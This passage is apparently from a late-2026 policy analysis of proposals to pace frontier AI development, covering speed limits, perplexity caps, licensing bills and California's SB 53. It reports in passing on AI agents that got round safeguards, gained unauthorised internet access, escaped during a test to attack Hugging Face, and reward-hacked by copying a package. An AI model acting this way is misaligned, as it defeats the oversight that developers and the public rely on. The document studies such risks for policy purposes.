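A limit on growth per year would compare each year's best model with the previous year's. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, so returning to the earlier speed would roughly halve the rate of progress. A company that expected such a limit would have a reason to finish its strongest model before it took effect, because every later allowance would start from that model. Unless the rule also tested safeguards, a company that had neglected them could advance as fast as one that had improved them.

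How much AI research happens without people is the measure most relevant to the organisations' fears. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists figures that a company could publish, including the share of research that AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. Outsiders would struggle to check these figures. METR had unusual access to Anthropic in October 2026 and found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as without it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

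A company could also formally comply with a rule about human involvement while involving people very little. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 experiments a week, and ten employees have to approve them. In a 40-hour week, the employees have 24 minutes for each decision. If the agents propose 10,000 experiments a week, people can still approve every one, but they have only 2.4 minutes for each.

### Halting or slowing recursive self-improvement

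FLI wants governments to stop recursive self-improvement. In *Statement*, a response to the UN General Assembly on 24 September, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to adopt licensing and liability rules and to halt the development of the most dangerous AI capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Four days later Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, called for pressure on AI companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately. Companies could do this without waiting for the new law that a compulsory halt would usually need.

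Deciding what to halt is difficult. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes three stages: people do the research with help from AI, then AI does most of it under human supervision, and finally AI builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks the industry has reached the middle stage. Banning all AI help would take away tools that engineers already use every day. If only the final stage were banned, companies could still come very close to it, and the ban might take effect only when the danger was already serious.

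On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal "speed limit" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic had adopted only 14 days for itself. Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during that time.

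Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, strongly criticises the offer. He compares AI development to driving fast through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing to do is stop the car. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will pass between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation would then add up to 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for the industry would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is within the year or two he thinks would make a real difference. On these assumptions, the industry rule might provide enough time, but Anthropic's would not.

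Even the longer figure is probably too high, because older models would keep speeding up research during each wait. The wait also begins only when training ends, so a company could use an unfinished version of the new model before then. A law would have to cover unfinished models and define how much better a model must be before the wait applies.

### The pacing powers in the SAFE AI Act

In early December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to address pacing and recursive self-improvement directly. The Sanders-Casar bill would already ban systems that can automate AI research, but unlike the draft, it includes no power to set the pace of AI progress.

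The draft would let CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, make companies state a limit on how fast their models' capabilities may grow and keep to it. CAISI could also limit the inputs to development, presumably including compute. It could require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

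This wording would let CAISI replace a test that stopped being useful, or that a company had found a way round, without waiting for Congress. But the strength of the law would depend on who ran CAISI. Under an administration that wanted faster AI progress, CAISI could accept loose bounds or decide that two and a half minutes per experiment was "meaningful" oversight.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt dangerous work almost at once. The UN panel reported in July that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, AI would be handling tasks between 6 and 23 times as complex by the time the main rules applied. Maloy was the draft's only Republican backer.

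### OpenAI's proposal and perplexity

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Their proposal argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason for wanting limits even on a perfectly aligned system: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and as people themselves became more capable. Downes (2026), in a short comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thought this amounted to having no limits at all.

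The yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested perplexity eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage that it did not see in training and, before each word, estimates how likely every possible next word is. Testers then look at the probabilities it gave to the words that really came next. Suppose the passage has three words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

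- Product of the probabilities: 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64
- Geometric mean (here the cube root): 1/4
- Perplexity (one divided by the mean): 4

The model had a perplexity of 4, which means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

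Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most progress in AI comes from better prediction. He expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to pass it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the tools now used to look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning.

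Perplexity can reveal a change of pace that saturated tests would miss. Pachocki released perplexity figures for 13 models, measured on a sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a year of progress at the old rate would take 51 days. However, the sample was small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is partly an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

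Perplexity doesn't suit Altman and Brockman's aim of limiting AI relative to people well. Language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years, even when they were much worse at almost everything else. A perplexity score therefore doesn't show how far a model exceeds human ability in ways that matter for control. Yudkowsky made the related objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Developers could still choose a cautious limit, but they would be guessing which abilities a model would gain just before reaching it.

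### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss captures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing working code and so on. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from Kaplan's article for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's capability index:

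| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

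Kaplan's second point is that companies could game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong, with almost no drawback. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to words containing Z in the test. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

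Companies can also get different scores without cheating. Models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/4 as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the word is just as likely, but the perplexity is 2. Testers could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all the companies.

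Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks helped cause some recent incidents. The OpenAI agent that copied a software package and received a high reward is an example of such training going wrong. If Kaplan is right, limiting only loss could make the models that companies do build more dangerous.

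Larsen and colleagues, who work at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, share much of this concern. They think it plausible that further training could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held. If someone stole those discoveries, or a company broke the agreement, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They would still welcome the proposal because it would gain some time and give the industry a standard to improve on.

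Kaplan would track loss together with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of these is easy to measure well. But a company trying to hide its progress would have to distort several measures at once, and auditors could investigate if the measures moved in different directions.

### Promises to pause

AI companies have previously promised to slow down. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model's abilities needed safeguards that the company did not yet have.

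In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause development on its own. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports.

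Critics thought Anthropic had abandoned a safety promise when it became inconvenient. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that by competing to lead the industry, Anthropic encourages its rivals both to improve their safety practices and to race towards superintelligence.

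Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down since then. In his second essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

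A company can slow down alone. Both companies did so briefly, and neither waited for the other. Amodei says that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China is seldom longer than six to twelve months. A company can lose six weeks and still compete, but its rivals would overtake it if it stopped for the year or two that he thinks alignment could use.

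The critics are right that a voluntary promise is weak protection. Anthropic's founders cared unusually strongly about safety, but the company still withdrew its main promise when keeping it might have meant falling behind. It describes its new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and it now has public shareholders who may lose money if it waits. The recent delays have some value, but the company chose how long they would last and can end them when it likes.

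Both sides' arguments support a rule that binds all the leading developers. If competition makes a long delay impractical for one company alone, the others have to wait too. Companies can't easily arrange this among themselves, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. An American law would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. A lead of six to twelve months would allow the United States to slow down by several months without falling behind, but a delay of two years would need Chinese cooperation or much tighter controls on chips.

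Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not apply until mid-2028. Until then, the pace of progress will mostly depend on AI companies' own decisions. Anthropic, for example, has said that in January it will either start training its next model or, if its safeguards are not yet good enough, extend the delay.

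## Licensing and the power to block a model

A licensing law would take some of these decisions away from the companies. A developer would need the government's approval before it released a powerful model and, under the strictest proposals, before it trained one. American regulators already approve medicines and nuclear reactors in advance, and *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centrist Washington think tank Third Way, argues that frontier models should face mandatory vetting too. The paper also cites cars, but they are a weaker precedent because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards.

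A power to block a model is weaker than a licensing requirement, because a company can release the model unless the government stops it. The difference matters most when officials are overworked or can't agree, because the company can then release a model that would have stayed off the market under a licensing system.

The United States already has an informal version of approval. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was planning an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks this formalised government approval. No statute set out what OpenAI had to show or how long officials could take.

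### What the organisations ask for

FLI wants the strictest system. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) made four demands of every country. Besides a halt to recursive self-improvement and other very dangerous capabilities, he called for:

- licences that force companies to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe, both before they develop it and before they release it
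- liability for AI companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
- exclusion from the market of companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

The word "guarantee" makes the proposed licences much harder to get. Medicines regulators don't ask for a guarantee, and the UN panel found that scientists can't yet give one for AI agents. If officials took the word literally, they would refuse every frontier model, and the licence would work like the conditional ban in FLI's 2025 statement. If they accepted strong evidence instead, some models would probably pass.

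Few countries have a frontier developer to license, but most could act on the demand to exclude models from their markets. A developer would lose little revenue if a small country excluded its model, but could lose a great deal if the European Union did.

Twenty organisations agreed on more modest terms in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate on 16 September (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Two days earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block models and a legal duty of care for AI companies, but that their draft would also override state AI laws. The signers said that a federal law should, at a minimum, require companies to meet enforceable safety standards set by the government and to have their models independently audited. They said it should also leave states free to set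 stricter rules.

The signers included FLI, the CAIS Action Fund, Encode, Secure AI Project and the Alliance for Secure AI. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed too. Malo Bourgon of MIRI was one of five people who signed as individuals.

The letter doesn't mention licences. A law that set standards, required audits and fined companies for violations after release would satisfy it. This is probably one reason so many groups signed, and it explains how FLI could sign too and then demand much more eight days later.

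### From application to decision

Three proposals in Congress show how approval might work. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that would also let CAISI limit the pace of progress, the government would set safety standards and test models against them.

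A company that wanted to build a successor to its best model would start by submitting documents. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the July act requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework sets out what the company counts as a catastrophic risk, how it will assess such risks, how it will protect the model from theft, and how it will decide whether to release the model or use it internally. If the law also required approval before training, the company could add its planned compute and security arrangements, but it couldn't predict with any confidence what the model would be able to do.

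The proposals differ on who would test the finished model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the company. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would use independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that test models and check safety practices. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends private verifiers on the grounds that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such verifiers, expects them to compete to improve their methods. It also likes that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. But verifiers may also compete for customers by being lenient. Government evaluators wouldn't have that incentive, though they would have political superiors.

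The evaluators need a standard for judging the results. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text from Trahan's office, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. It would accept a developer's precautions if the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Regulators judge medicines in a similar way, but they have clinical trials to rely on. Aviation regulators can require that a catastrophic failure be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate that from the failure rates of parts. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI system that might deceive its operators, so an evaluator would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the model helps novices with pathogens or how often monitoring software catches it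 misbehaving.

An official, probably in the Commerce Department, would then approve the model, refuse it or ask for changes. A company could normally challenge a refusal in court. American judges usually ask whether the agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons, rather than repeat the technical assessment. The model would generally stay off the market during the case.

How much protection this gives depends on when a company needs approval. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would miss models meant only for internal use, such as the prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act would do better by requiring tests before a company deployed a model even internally, but the Hugging Face agents escaped during a test. A regulator would therefore also need rules for how companies run dangerous tests. Only FLI's demand for approval before development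 would involve the government early enough to impose such rules on every model, and at that stage officials would be judging the company's precautions rather than the model.

### Four proposals compared

Anthropic sent its own draft bill to members of Congress in the autumn. Politico published it on 16 October, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it was genuine. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. The table lists the bill alongside the three proposals from members of Congress, which Hashim and colleagues compared in early December.

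| Proposal | Who tests | Standard | Power to block | Start | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard | Government can block dangerous models | July version: main rules due within 180 days | Trahan published a summary on 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Federal approval for each advanced model | No release without approval | Not reported | Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
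| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards set by government | Commerce Secretary can block release | Emergency powers almost at once; most rules after 18 months | Discussion draft of 2 December |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom developers may pay | No federal standard for a safe model | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Not reported | Leaked on 16 October |

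The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the conditions in the letter of 16 September. It includes binding standards, outside testing and room for stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The Act would also make developers liable for some of what their models do. The revised FRONTIER Act would also allow stronger state laws, but it fails the letter's first condition because the government would set no binding safety standard.

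Of the four, only the MONITOR Act would require a company to wait for approval. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Schiff (2026) had explained part of his thinking in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wanted "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and thought only legislation could make every company accept them.

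None of these proposals was close to a vote. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators of both parties expected no AI bill to move. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Democrats will take control of Congress in January, which should help, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and Trump could veto them.

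### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

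The attack on Hugging Face shows how demanding this standard is. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but they injured nobody and the damage was surely far below $1 billion. To block the model, officials would have had to show that it was about to do something much worse. The threshold also doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. A model with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage has an expected cost of $2 billion, but a judge might reasonably say that a 1% risk is not imminent.

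Commerce would have to make that case to a federal court before it could stop the model. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", objected that it does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge would be unlikely to ignore that harm, since it would be the subject of the government's petition. But the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress meant the harm of blocking the model to count for more, because the statute mentions only that harm.

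Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, expected the evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", because they could certify themselves. Anthropic's draft would bar developers from making payment depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to please the developer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed.

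Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court to restrict a frontier model. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, objected that a law that overrides the states should at least let federal rules change over time. Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. In July, according to Capitol Releases, Purser had called the FRONTIER Act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date", although it too overrode some state laws.

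Hashim liked parts of the proposal, including its provisions on company security and some means of dealing with AI research done by AI. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Cimino thus conceded part of Calvin's objection, but he left the court procedure as it was. It is strange for a company that says AI might soon become catastrophically dangerous to ask for a law that would let the government act only when the catastrophe was imminent.

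### Whether licences would protect large companies

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to regulate it. Licensing is especially vulnerable to this, because an agency that decides who may enter a market can keep out newcomers. Between 1938 and 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, admitted no new major carriers. Suspicion is therefore reasonable when a leading company asks for licensing, as OpenAI did in 2023 according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

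Supporters of licensing can answer that the law need not apply to small companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the three levels of the July FRONTIER Act. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish basic information and report incidents. Only those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a safety framework and an annual audit. The top level, for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, would probably have covered about five companies. If an audit cost $5 million, three years of audits would add 1.5% to a $1 billion budget, which would not keep many serious competitors out.

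Delay could hurt a new company more than fees would. The company may have nothing to sell while officials review its first important model, whereas Google can keep selling its older models. A fixed deadline for decisions would reduce this problem. Congress could also forbid the regulator to consider whether the market needs another developer, a test the Civil Aeronautics Board used to apply to airlines. Third Way says a credible system must be "pro-competitive".

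Large companies would still have influence over the standards themselves, because they employ most of the people who understand frontier models and a regulator will need their advice. Exempting small companies does not solve this problem. However, it exists under every kind of AI regulation, and it is arguably worse when companies write their own safety frameworks and choose their own auditors.

### Expertise and speed

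CAISI, which would do much of the work, had a budget of $15 million in 2026. A developer that just met the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion over three years would spend about 22 times as much each year. Third Way thinks the budget is too small for CAISI to assess models systematically, whether it does the testing itself or supervises private verifiers.

Congress could fix much of this with money. According to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than ordinary federal salaries. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The July bill was drafted less carefully on who would run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another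 LessWrong essay, points out that the bill creates the under secretary's office in a single line among the definitions, though the under secretary would have to write most of the rules within 180 days.

Britain's experience with AISI suggests that a government can hire capable testers, but the errors in AISI's instructions to its agents show that capable testers can still produce flawed tests.

Speed is a harder problem. Suppose five companies each finish an important new model every three months, and a team of evaluators needs six weeks to review one. That makes 20 reviews a year, and one team could finish about eight. An agency with two teams would leave four models unreviewed. If the law also covered models that companies use only internally, the number of reviews might double, and the agency would need five teams.

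Those four models would have to wait under a licence, but some proposals would let them go on sale without a review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but would let developers go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute concluded that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has enough staff to keep up. A government could weaken the law by cutting the agency's budget, without repealing anything.

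A strict licence creates the opposite problem, since a shortage of staff would delay useful products along with dangerous ones. But six weeks is not long by the standards of other regulated industries, and Anthropic postponed its next model by at least that long without any law requiring it. The delay is much easier to justify for a model with important new abilities than for a small update, so the definition of a substantial change matters a good deal. The July FRONTIER Act left that definition to one of the rules due within 180 days, but such definitions can take far longer. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and the institute notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count.

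### Open-weight and foreign models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it up, so anyone can download and run it. If Commerce ordered OpenAI to withdraw a dangerous model, OpenAI could switch it off for every customer, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once thousands of people have copies. An emergency power to block these models is therefore almost useless after release, and only approval in advance could control them. The evaluators would also have to test versions with the safeguards removed, because users can remove them with a little extra training.

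An American licence would not bind a Chinese developer. The United States could exclude the developer's products, as FLI proposes, and large American companies would comply. But it could not easily stop individuals or criminals from downloading a model that a Chinese company had put on the internet. If Amodei is right about how short the American lead is, officials who blocked an American model because of something it could do would often see a foreign model do the same within a year.

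This is a serious weakness if the danger is misuse, though a year would still be useful. Software companies could fix flaws that the blocked model had found, and governments could improve their defences against a particular kind of biological attack. The objection is weaker against a law meant to prevent loss of control, because the most capable systems are the most likely to escape their operators, and as long as American companies build those systems, an American regulator has authority over those companies. If a Chinese company took the lead, the United States would need an international agreement.

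### Abuse by the government

A government with the power to block dangerous models can also use it for political reasons. Anthropic has more reason than most companies to worry about this. It asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

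The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

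Under a licensing law, Anthropic would have had to ask the same administration for permission to sell its next model. Officials could have refused, citing safety, delayed their decision, or made approval depend on Anthropic dropping its conditions on surveillance. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic's draft bill reflects this fear, and that the company worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether it can enforce rules against everyone.

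The fear is reasonable, but the Pentagon did all this without a licensing law. Third Way points out that the White House also has considerable control over releases already, through executive orders and export controls. A good statute could reduce that discretion by listing the only grounds on which officials may refuse a model, requiring written reasons and setting a deadline. OpenAI had none of these protections when it waited for permission to release GPT-5.6. A vague statute would make things worse by giving legal force to what is now an informal request. All three proposals from members of Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president.

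Anthropic would make officials go to court before blocking a model. This protects companies well, but litigation can take months, and a system that is copying itself onto other computers could keep spreading in that time. PolicyRisk reports that the July FRONTIER Act would instead have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million for ignoring the order. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than a day, so the bill's threat of criminal charges would probably have been the main deterrent.

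Congress could combine the two approaches by letting Commerce stop a model immediately, but only for a short period, such as 30 days, unless a court extended it. MIRI's draft treaty limits its director's emergency powers in a similar way. The judge could hear evidence from independent evaluators and weigh the harm on both sides. Officials could still act in time to stop a dangerous model, but a president who wanted to punish a company would have to produce evidence within a month.

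## Disclosure and audit laws, and whether federal law should override the states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents. Illinois will also require them to hire outside auditors. No American AI law yet lets a regulator block a model. The Trump administration and some members of Congress want federal law to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws.

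### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly had a much stronger law. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers would have had to hire an outside auditor and, before training, have a way to shut the whole system down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused serious harm, the state could have fined its developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

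The CAIS Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 with Encode and Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns on economic policy. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He also thought it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. A law based on what each model can do might have met both objections, but regulators still lack a reliable way to measure that.

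Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose something better. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. It compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. Wiener based SB 53 on the report. Encode, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project sponsored the new bill, and FLI, Redwood Research and Anthropic supported it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw similar bills in New York and Michigan as part of a general shift from liability towards transparency.

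Legislators weakened even this milder bill before passing it. They removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, who include many of the people companies hire to test models. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

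### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework much like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, including an explanation of how it uses outside evaluators. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It can redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the original for five years.

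California's SB 53 sets no standard for the framework, so a company could write a weak one. But the company has to follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The company can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have prevented a change like the one Anthropic made in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

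Vague wording can also make a framework hard to enforce, and a company that writes its own rules has a reason to leave some of them ambiguous. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The rules do not cover an employee who takes the same concern to a journalist or an outside evaluator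 such as METR.

### Whether a developer must report a near miss

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while SB 53 was in force, yet it is unclear whether the law obliged OpenAI to report it. California requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

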